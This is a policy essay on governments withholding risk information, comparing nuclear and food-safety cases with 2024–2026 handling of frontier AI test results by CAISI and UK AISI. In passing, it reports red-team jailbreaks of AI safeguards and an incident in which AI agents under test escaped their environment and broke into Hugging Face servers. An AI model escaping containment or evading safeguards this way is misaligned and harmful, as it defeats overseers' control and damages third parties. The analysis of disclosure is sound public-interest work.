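A harder objection is that silence may preserve trust while it lasts. In both medical cases, the harm researchers measured began when the truth came out. If the CIA's ruse had stayed secret, more Pakistani children would probably have been vaccinated.

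Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency loses 10 points of trust if it admits a mistake, none if it hides the mistake successfully, and 25 if it is found to have hidden it. The agency then loses less trust on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Nobody knows the real chance, and an agency that cares only about its reputation could reasonably take that risk.

The agency would also be risking public trust in other bodies. If discovery also lowers trust in five related agencies by 3 points each, the total loss rises to 40 points, and silence preserves trust overall only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The agency has little reason to count the 15 points that the others would lose.

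Preserving trust can also do harm, because people act on it. The Utah families who believed the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, for example, kept giving their children fresh milk.

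## What happens to regulation when the silence is discovered?

Most governments that kept quiet about a risk later changed the rules, though not always because the public had found out. The table counts officials as knowing about a risk from the year they had a finding or forecast that gave them grounds for concern, often well before they had proof.

| Case | Officials knew | Discovery | Main reform | Type of reform |
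|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada fallout | 1953 | 1979 | 1990 | Compensation |
| Detroit reactor | 1956 | 1956 | 1957 | Duty to publish |
| Windscale fire | 1957 | 1988 | 1959 | Licensing of reactors |
| Minamata | 1959 | 1968 | 1971 | Environment agency separate from the trade ministry |
| US reactor cooling tests | 1971 | 1971 | 1974 | Regulator split from promoter |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | Duty to notify other countries |
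| Chernobyl, France | 1986 | 1986 | 2006 | Duty to publish, independent regulator |
| Mad cow disease | 1988 | 1996 | 2000 | Regulator split from promoter |
| Grenfell cladding | 2002 | 2021 | 2018 | Prohibition |
| Fukushima | 2006 | 2011 | 2012 | Regulator split from promoter |
| 737 MAX | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Duty on manufacturers to tell the regulator |

Some of these dates are debatable. In the Minamata case, for instance, 1968 is when the government confirmed what a university had said publicly nine years earlier. Japan also created its Environment Agency in response to several pollution diseases, including Minamata disease.

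The most common reform is to separate the regulator from the promoter. Governments clearly did this in three of the cases, and something close to it after Minamata and in France.

### Why separation?

After an accident, investigators usually find that a machine, a rule or an operator failed, so the obvious remedy is to improve the machine, the rule or the training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to Three Mile Island this way, with stricter requirements and more attention to human error, according to its official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

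Remedies such as more testing look inadequate once people discover that officials kept silent about a risk. The officials already had the information and a reason to withhold it, so more tests would only give them more to withhold. Reformers can remove that reason by giving the job of promoting the industry to someone else, or they can require officials to publish what they know.

The best evidence comes from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because Congress twice found it keeping quiet about reactor safety when no accident had happened.

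In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC learned this only in June, when a commissioner disclosed it during budget hearings. The AEC then refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the report. In August, it approved construction by three to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor.

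The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether Congress should split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, Congress passed a law in August 1957 that made the advisers' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, on insurance for reactor owners.

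The second silence concerned emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system should flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long (a real one was 144 inches). Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model. Nobody had expected this result, and it cast doubt on the calculations behind real emergency cooling systems. It did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways.

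The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public, and even from the congressional committee, while it drafted new safety rules. At the time, power companies were complaining about slow licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new kind of reactor. News of the tests came out anyway. Critics demanded that all 11 operating plants shut down, and the AEC held 135 days of hearings, which led to small but important changes in the rules. Walker and Wellock think the AEC's behaviour made the charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety more credible, a notable concession from historians employed by its successor.

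Congress split the AEC in 1974, partly because of the cooling tests. The agency had also lost credibility in disputes over waste heat, radiation limits and a proposed waste site in Kansas. After the oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. The NRC says that both supporters and critics of nuclear power favoured the split by then, though they probably wanted different results from it.

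### Disasters without concealment

Governments also separate regulators from promoters after disasters in which concealment isn't the main complaint. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The British energy department both promoted oil production and regulated its safety. A public inquiry found the department's inspections superficial, and in 1991 the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to a separate body. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, the United States similarly broke up the agency that both regulated offshore drilling and collected money from it.

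Carpenter and Sin observed in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say disasters lead to regulation. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues suggest some exceptions in *Recalibrating risk* (2017): mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina produced no significant regulatory change, whereas Congress set up its acid rain programme in 1990 without any crisis. The cases they study are oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by some reform, so they can explain how reform happens after a disaster but not how often.

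*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists several factors that decide whether reform is serious or cosmetic, including the severity of the harm, clear victims and villains, and whether reformers already had a plan that opponents had blocked. Balleisen marks Deepwater Horizon as a possible case of cosmetic reform. He also notes that reform often takes a decade or more, which makes France's 20 years seem less unusual.

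This research does not test the effect of silence separately, but the list suggests that discovering the silence might give people someone in government to blame and remove the excuse that nobody could have known. Discovery could also help advocates of a stalled plan to divide an agency, such as the idea of splitting the AEC, which had made no progress since the 1950s.

Some reforms came before the silence was discovered, so the discovery can't have caused them. Britain began licensing reactors 29 years before it opened the Windscale papers, and England banned combustible cladding on new tall blocks of flats three years before anyone leaked the 2001 fire tests. In most of the other cases, people learned of the harm and the silence at about the same time. British ministers had a second reason to create the Food Standards Agency, because an outbreak of *E. coli* in Scotland had killed about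 20 people in the winter of 1996–97.

Silence probably has more effect on what kind of reform a government chooses than on whether it reforms. Even this conclusion relies heavily on two episodes at a single American agency.

### Did Chernobyl lead to overcorrection?

A frightened or distrustful public may push a government to restrict an industry more than the danger warrants. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure this for Chernobyl in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compared the growth in operating reactors before and after 1986 in 34 countries. The average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards, and most of the decline was in democracies. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to about 389 fewer reactors.

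Countries without those reactors burned more fossil fuel. The three economists used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much the air in the nearest city improved when a nuclear plant started up. They calculated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, so 389 plants would have saved about 318 million years.

They warn readers not to take this figure literally, and it is probably much too high. It assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the old pace for almost four decades. They attribute 173 of the missing reactors to the United States, where utilities had ordered no new ones since 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, and by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, according to Power Magazine's *The Big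 Picture*. Reactors also take years to build, so a sudden fall in openings in the late 1980s must largely reflect decisions from the 1970s. The units don't match either, since the 389 are reactors but the estimate of cleaner air is for whole plants, which often have two or more reactors.

Even if the estimate of 318 million years of life lost were 100 times too high, the loss would still be about 3 million years. The estimated 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe from Chernobyl's fallout would amount to 320,000 years if each death took 20 years of life. Fewer reactors also mean fewer chances of another meltdown, a benefit that Makarin and colleagues could not quantify. They found that it was partly offset because democracies kept older reactors running, and older reactors have more accidents.

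### How much of this was due to secrecy?

Discovering the silence probably does little to change regulation. Makarin and colleagues mention the Soviet delay in telling local people about Chernobyl but do not test whether it mattered. They attribute the political turn against nuclear power after the accident to lobbying. Donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress became associated with anti-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl. In Britain, MPs sponsored by the mining unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power, mostly from 1987 onwards, while MPs sponsored by other unions did not.

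The authorities were confused after the Three Mile Island accident, but much more open than they were after Chernobyl. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013), a study of 31 countries, found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide negative effect on reactor construction. Openness may not explain the difference between the two cases, because Chernobyl was a far worse accident.

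Comparing France with neighbouring Italy is more useful. In May 1986, French officials played down the Chernobyl cloud, while Italy restricted sales of milk and vegetables. Italy then turned against nuclear power more sharply than France did, the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy had driven the reaction. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their last reactors closed in 1990. France went on opening reactors until 1999, although most of those were already under construction at the time of the accident.

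Germany's reaction to Fukushima supports the same conclusion. Germany closed about half its nuclear plants, although the officials who had kept quiet were Japanese. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (cited by Makarin and colleagues) estimates the social cost at three to eight billion euros a year, much of it from air pollution.

Taiwan is the best case on the other side. Lovering argues in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that opposition to nuclear power there was partly opposition to the authoritarian government that had built the plants with little regard for local objections. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025. But people there were rejecting a whole system of government rather than reacting to the discovery of one hidden risk.

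### Undoing the reforms

Governments that want an industry to grow tend to lose patience with strict regulators. France and the United States have both reorganised nuclear safety oversight since the start of 2025, in quite different ways.

France used to have a safety authority that made decisions and a separate institute that assessed risks. On 1 January 2025 it merged almost all of the institute into a new authority, the ASNR. The title of the merger law, quoted in ASNR (2026), refers to "the challenge" of reviving the nuclear industry. The government hoped a single body would review new reactors faster. In the Assemblée nationale, the law's defenders argued that it was more about preventing accidents than about combining the institute's 1,600 employees with 500 officials.

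CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a paper from a French trade union, objects that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. The worry is reasonable, because when ASN and IRSN were separate, an outsider could compare IRSN's advice with ASN's decision, whereas a disagreement inside one organisation is easier to hide. But the merger does not recreate a conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, because the merged body, ASNR, is independent of ministers and does not promote nuclear power. The 2006 transparency law also remains, and in June 2026 ASNR and two bodies that deal with public information, HCTISN and ANCCLI, reaffirmed their commitment to it in a joint statement, *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence*.

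In its first annual report, ASNR says it is fully operational and describes demands for simpler rules, particularly for small reactors. It has also drawn up its first strategy for dialogue with civil society. Nobody seems to have caught ASNR hiding anything, but it is less than two years old, and most of the silences in the table lasted longer than that.

The American changes come closer to reversing the 1974 split. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations by November 2026, and consider nuclear power's benefits for the economy and national security alongside safety. The order also required the NRC to cut its expert advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. The AEC withheld this committee's report on the Detroit reactor in 1956.

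The order argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the downsides, and that very few reactors had opened as a result. This argument has some force. Makarin and colleagues say the NRC takes six to seven years to approve a plant, and their pollution estimates, even heavily discounted, suggest that too much caution can kill people. American demand for electricity is also rising, and data centres accounted for about half the growth in 2025, according to CFR's *What Is Nuclear Energy and Why Is It Making a Comeback*. *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Carter and Larsen, 2025) describes bipartisan support for nuclear power in Congress.

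The AEC reasoned in a similar way. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that unnecessary regulation would end nuclear power before it got started, and a year later the AEC was withholding its advisers' doubts. A regulator can weigh benefits against risks without hiding the risks, but an NRC that has to count the industry's growth as a benefit has more to lose from publishing bad news than it did before.

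### Did silence buy the industry time?

Official silence usually gained time. British beef stayed on sale without an official warning for eight years after ministers first heard of their civil servants' worries. Japan's nuclear operators had at least five years without having to pay for better defences against tsunamis. The US Atomic Energy Commission did worst. It gained a few months by hiding its cooling tests, then spent a year and a half on hearings about them.

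The severity of the later consequences depended mostly on whether the silence had kept anyone from preventing the harm. If the regulator had published what it knew about tsunamis in 2006, the Tokyo Electric Power Company would have found it much harder to put off protecting Fukushima Daiichi. The whole Japanese nuclear industry suffered for the accident, and no reactor in the country ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

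At Windscale and in France, officials played down accidents that had already happened, so candour could not have prevented them. The silence did little harm to the nuclear industry. Britain had 38 reactors by 1985, three years before it released the Windscale papers.

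## What have governments said and withheld about frontier AI?

The British public waited 30 years to learn that Harold Macmillan had withheld the Windscale report. With frontier AI, people already know that governments hold unpublished test results, but mostly do not know what the results are. The kinds of minutes, diaries and memos that settled what happened in the older cases are still in closed files, so most of the evidence about the United States comes from a lawsuit, letters from members of Congress, and journalists quoting unnamed sources. The British government has published more, but it also chooses what to publish.

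### The report that never came out

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the US Commerce Department, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety group. The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. They also found that some categories in NIST's guide to AI risks were too vague to be useful.

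The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that a report on the exercise was finished but never published. Anonymous sources told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing this kind of work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

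If the anonymous accounts are right, officials were more worried about their new bosses than about the public. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its guide, and one participant suspected that the report was withheld because of this dispute. But the same plan called for more such exercises, so the administration had no obvious objection to the testing itself. Officials may also simply have overlooked the report during the change of government.

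NIST had a good reason to keep the 139 methods private, because instructions for getting past a safeguard are dangerous. It could still have published how many there were, the kinds of harm involved and the problems with its own guide. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the people who could repair the systems probably learned about the faults, but the people using the systems did not.

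### Opportunity instead of safety

In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean abandoning every safety concern. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. In October, he accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it.

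Vance and Sacks were giving opinions in a public argument, and nobody has shown that either man had seen contrary test results and left them out. No document shows that their statements encouraged silence, but they may have, because civil servants who hear a vice-president dismiss a subject can guess how he would receive a report about it.

CAISI meanwhile continued testing. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations but published reports on only a few. The two reports that Senator Ted Budd cited in a June 2026 letter were about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without asking permission. American companies voluntarily give CAISI access to their unreleased models and might stop if it published everything it found. Keeping that access therefore requires some secrecy, but as a result Americans can more easily read their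 government's criticisms of a Chinese model than of the models most of them use.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements that same month, without explanation. The removal made it harder for the public to know what CAISI was testing, and therefore how to interpret its silence.

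### An instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and deciding which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing but that companies may find it risky to refuse to take part.

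A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

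Politicians from both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, supported the National Security Agency's role in testing models but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI could not publish its assessments and why the White House had removed two of the centre's directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Collin Burns was director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, though most accounts say he resigned.

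At least one report still came out. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests. UK AISI could probably have published this alone, so an American refusal might have achieved little. But Khanna pointed to press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although under Trump's AI plan the centre was supposed to study both and publish "as appropriate".

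The White House could not give the same instruction to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and published its own report in November.

### Rules that only companies could read

Ten days after signing the order, the government showed that it took the danger from AI seriously. On 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

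The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days, until the government lifted the restrictions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision.

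Officials were right not to explain how to get around the safeguards. But they could have said at the start that the problem was narrow and described the kind of harm it might cause. Businesses that had built products on the models could not tell whether their systems were in danger or whether the government wanted to keep the models away from foreigners.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to Axios but would not describe the contents. The order had classified the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The official said the White House would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

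The next day, officials showed the framework to invited companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Allied governments may not have known much more. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment on whether foreign governments would get early access to American models, and that Britain did not respond.

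Soon, unnamed people who had attended the meetings or heard about them described parts of the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covered only closed models (which people can use but not download), did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and had no process for companies to report incidents to the public. One source summarised the government's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". If these accounts are accurate, officials may have wanted to hide the framework's vagueness as much as anything sensitive in it, though none has said so.

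### The objections

The five senators wrote to the administration on the day the White House confirmed that the framework was ready. They accepted that the restrictions on Anthropic might be based on real security concerns, but they called the process "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked nine questions about it, including which laws the government was relying on and how a company could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

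The senators' main argument was about competition with China rather than public safety. Customers who cannot predict when the US government will switch off an American model may choose a Chinese one. The senators noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because AI share prices move for many reasons, but the worry about unpredictable access is reasonable.

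The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the Democrats that the rules should be public. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argued that the main purpose of testing a model is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. A secret framework cannot provide one, and people may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections. Londoño accepted that officials should withhold information that could aid a cyberattack, but saw no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

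More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government, but gave no evidence that this had happened yet.

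### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the group wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they agreed to and the legal basis for the arrangement. It stressed that it was not seeking classified information such as the cyber tests or the threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a body the White House set up in July to help companies and the government share information about software flaws.

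The group argued that the case was urgent because companies release new models every few weeks or months, and the government would have applied the secret rules to several of them by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended.

The government's first response, in September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost all of it. The legible parts showed little more than that the president's science adviser and chief technology officer had been involved in the discussions.

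Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents. But on 30 October, the government refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld documents, which covered 30 records and 60 pages.

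| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

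The government said it could not release any record, even in part. It warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". No court appears to have ruled on these reasons yet.

### Is national security a good reason?

Messages about trusted partners make up more than three-quarters of the pages, and national security is a strong reason for withholding them. A list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would help anyone hoping to steal the model. The government also says the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

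The reason is weaker for the framework itself. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official spoke of the framework as unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter rules than usual, so the two positions may be compatible. The official may also have been speaking imprecisely. A judge can settle the matter by reading the document in private.

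Publishing the framework could show foreign governments what the United States checks for and what it overlooks, which might justify removing some passages. But officials had already shown the framework to a room full of companies, and Axios had described some of its contents, so it is harder to believe that all seven pages are too dangerous to publish. National security also doesn't explain why the White House gave no reason in August, when Semafor asked for one and got no response.

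The reason for silencing CAISI has also become less convincing. The Journal's sources described a pause while the government implemented the order, but the framework was ready in August and CAISI had not resumed publishing in November. Officials do not seem to have announced when the pause will end.

### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn, the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting Trump's preferred term for AI. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), as the story was titled on ABC News, cites two former government officials who did not want to be named in case current staff suffered for it.

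Critics feared that the White House might change or bury the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The White House edited the Environmental Protection Agency's statements about New York's air in 2001, so the fear has some basis, but nobody has shown that it changed any of CAISSI's findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has had no permanent leader since July.

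The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. In September, he had also asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing", without saying how the government would check on them. The administration now admits that advanced AI could be dangerous, whereas Vance and Sacks sometimes treated the danger as a distraction in 2025. But it publishes less of what its own testers find.

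### Which American silences were strategic?

Calling a silence strategic requires evidence that officials had the information, chose not to share it and stated their own motive. The American episodes differ widely in how well they meet these criteria.

| Episode | Had the information | Chose not to share it | Stated their motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the October 2024 exercise | Yes | Unnamed sources | Unnamed sources |
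| Vance's and Sacks's statements, 2025 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Unpublished CAISI evaluations before June 2026 | Yes | Not shown for each one | No |
| Halt to CAISI reports, June 2026 | Yes | Unnamed sources, with support from later events | Unnamed sources |
| Restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, at first | National security, without details |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Yes, but it is a set of rules | Yes | Yes, in October |
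| CAISSI reporting to the White House, November 2026 | No withheld finding known | Not shown | No |

Only the framework clearly passes all three, and it may contain little about how dangerous any model is. It sets out how companies should deal with the government. Keeping it secret makes it hard for outsiders to judge the government's testing, but that is different from hiding a known danger, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with fallout in milk.

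The halt to CAISI's reports matters more for the public's knowledge of risk. The evidence that somebody ordered it is stronger than the table can show. The Journal's sources named a senior official, a Republican senator took the Journal's report seriously enough to write to him, and the White House did not deny it when given the chance. CAISI then published almost nothing. The motive is much less certain. Officials may have feared revealing dangerous details, wanted the National Security Agency to take over the work, or wanted to avoid bad news about American companies. They may have had all three motives.

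Nobody outside the government knows whether the unpublished evaluations contain anything alarming. They might show that the models are less dangerous than the companies have said. The silence is slightly worrying because an administration with reassuring results would have a reason to publish them, but a general rule against publishing would keep those results private too.

### Britain publishes a warning

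British MPs had been asking about AI incidents since the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what companies had to report after such an incident (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the government made a written statement to Parliament on AI incidents.

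The UK's most striking disclosure came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". His main evidence was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which UK AISI's two directors had sent him the day before. The institute published all four pages that afternoon at his request.

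The letter contains both measurements and judgements. The measurements track the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, defined as the time a person would need to do them. UK AISI had earlier found that this length was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold in a year, compared with nearly threefold when doubling every eight months.

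AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) gives the fullest quotations.

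Burnham kept the words "highly uncertain" when he read the conclusion to MPs. Ministers in the early 1990s, by contrast, had repeated the experts' conclusion about mad cow disease without its caveat. Burnham also said that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. This reassurance was not misleading, because he had just given MPs the grounds for doubt.

Some of Burnham's other evidence was weaker. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, but that investigations were continuing. Burnham also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations may have become quicker to notice or report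 AI's involvement, so the true increase could be smaller.

The disclosure also suited the prime minister. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. A frightening letter from his own experts helps him argue for it. That political benefit does not make the letter less accurate, but the public has yet to see how the government would handle a finding that embarrassed it.

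One of the compact's four principles is that governments and the public should hear about the risks of AI. The government's summary says developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. It does not say how much of this governments should pass on to the public.

### What does UK AISI keep to itself?

UK AISI publishes far more than its American counterpart, CAISI. It had already published the eight-month doubling time in December 2025. Some of its findings also appear in system cards, where companies describe how they tested a new model and what its limits are. Transformer notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

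When UK AISI's findings are published in a company's own system card, readers cannot tell whether the card includes everything the institute found or how urgently the institute wanted the company to act. The institute also has a reason to avoid offending companies, because it has no power to make them hand over their models or to stop a release.

The institute has sometimes withheld the names of the models it tests. In May 2024, it published results for five models and identified them only by colours. Anonymous results are a reasonable way to show the public general trends in what AI can do, but they do not warn customers which products to avoid.

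UK AISI's private advice to ministers is the largest gap in what the public can see. The November letter is public because the prime minister asked the institute to publish it. Nobody outside the government knows how many similar warnings came before it, or whether ministers received any that they chose not to release. UK AISI is part of a government department, whereas the Food Standards Agency can publish its own advice to ministers. People can request UK AISI's papers under freedom of information law, but the government can refuse on grounds that include national security and the need to discuss policy in private.

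None of this shows that UK AISI is hiding a danger. Some of what it withholds, such as methods for getting past safeguards, should stay secret. But its openness depends heavily on the goodwill of ministers and companies.

### China and the European Union

The Chinese government talks about the dangers of AI more openly than many people expect. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The committee issued a revised version a year later. Both versions describe dangers in general terms and do not reveal how particular Chinese models have performed in tests.

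Chinese companies must also assess the security of many public chatbots and register them with the authorities before launch. The authorities publish lists of the registered services but not the assessments. The assessments focus heavily on whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content, so publishing them might not reveal much about cyberattacks or loss of control. Outsiders have to rely on tests by foreign governments and independent researchers to learn how well Kimi K3's safeguards work.

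The European Union has put more of its approach into law. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to regulators. But the law requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The accompanying code of practice asks companies to send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. Officials there could therefore learn a great deal about frontier AI that European citizens don't know.

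Keeping these reports confidential would not automatically be official silence. A regulator needs confidential information to do its job, and a company may write a franker report if its competitors cannot read it. The important question is what the office will do when a report shows a serious danger in a model that millions of people already use. The office has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will act.

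### Who backed the international report?

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to a joint government statement on the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The European Union and about 30 countries, including Britain and China, backed it. The United States backed the first edition in 2025, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

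The American refusal kept no information from the public, because anyone can read the report, which relies mostly on published research. But the refusal shows that the US government was unwilling to endorse a shared account of the risks four months before it reportedly told its testers to stop publishing their own accounts.

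## How far do the earlier cases apply to AI?

CAISI and UK AISI, which test frontier AI for the American and British governments, both belong to departments that also want the AI industry to grow. Britain's agriculture ministry was in a similar position with beef. But neither CAISI nor UK AISI approves models for sale, so unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the 737 MAX, they have no earlier approval to defend when they find a fault.

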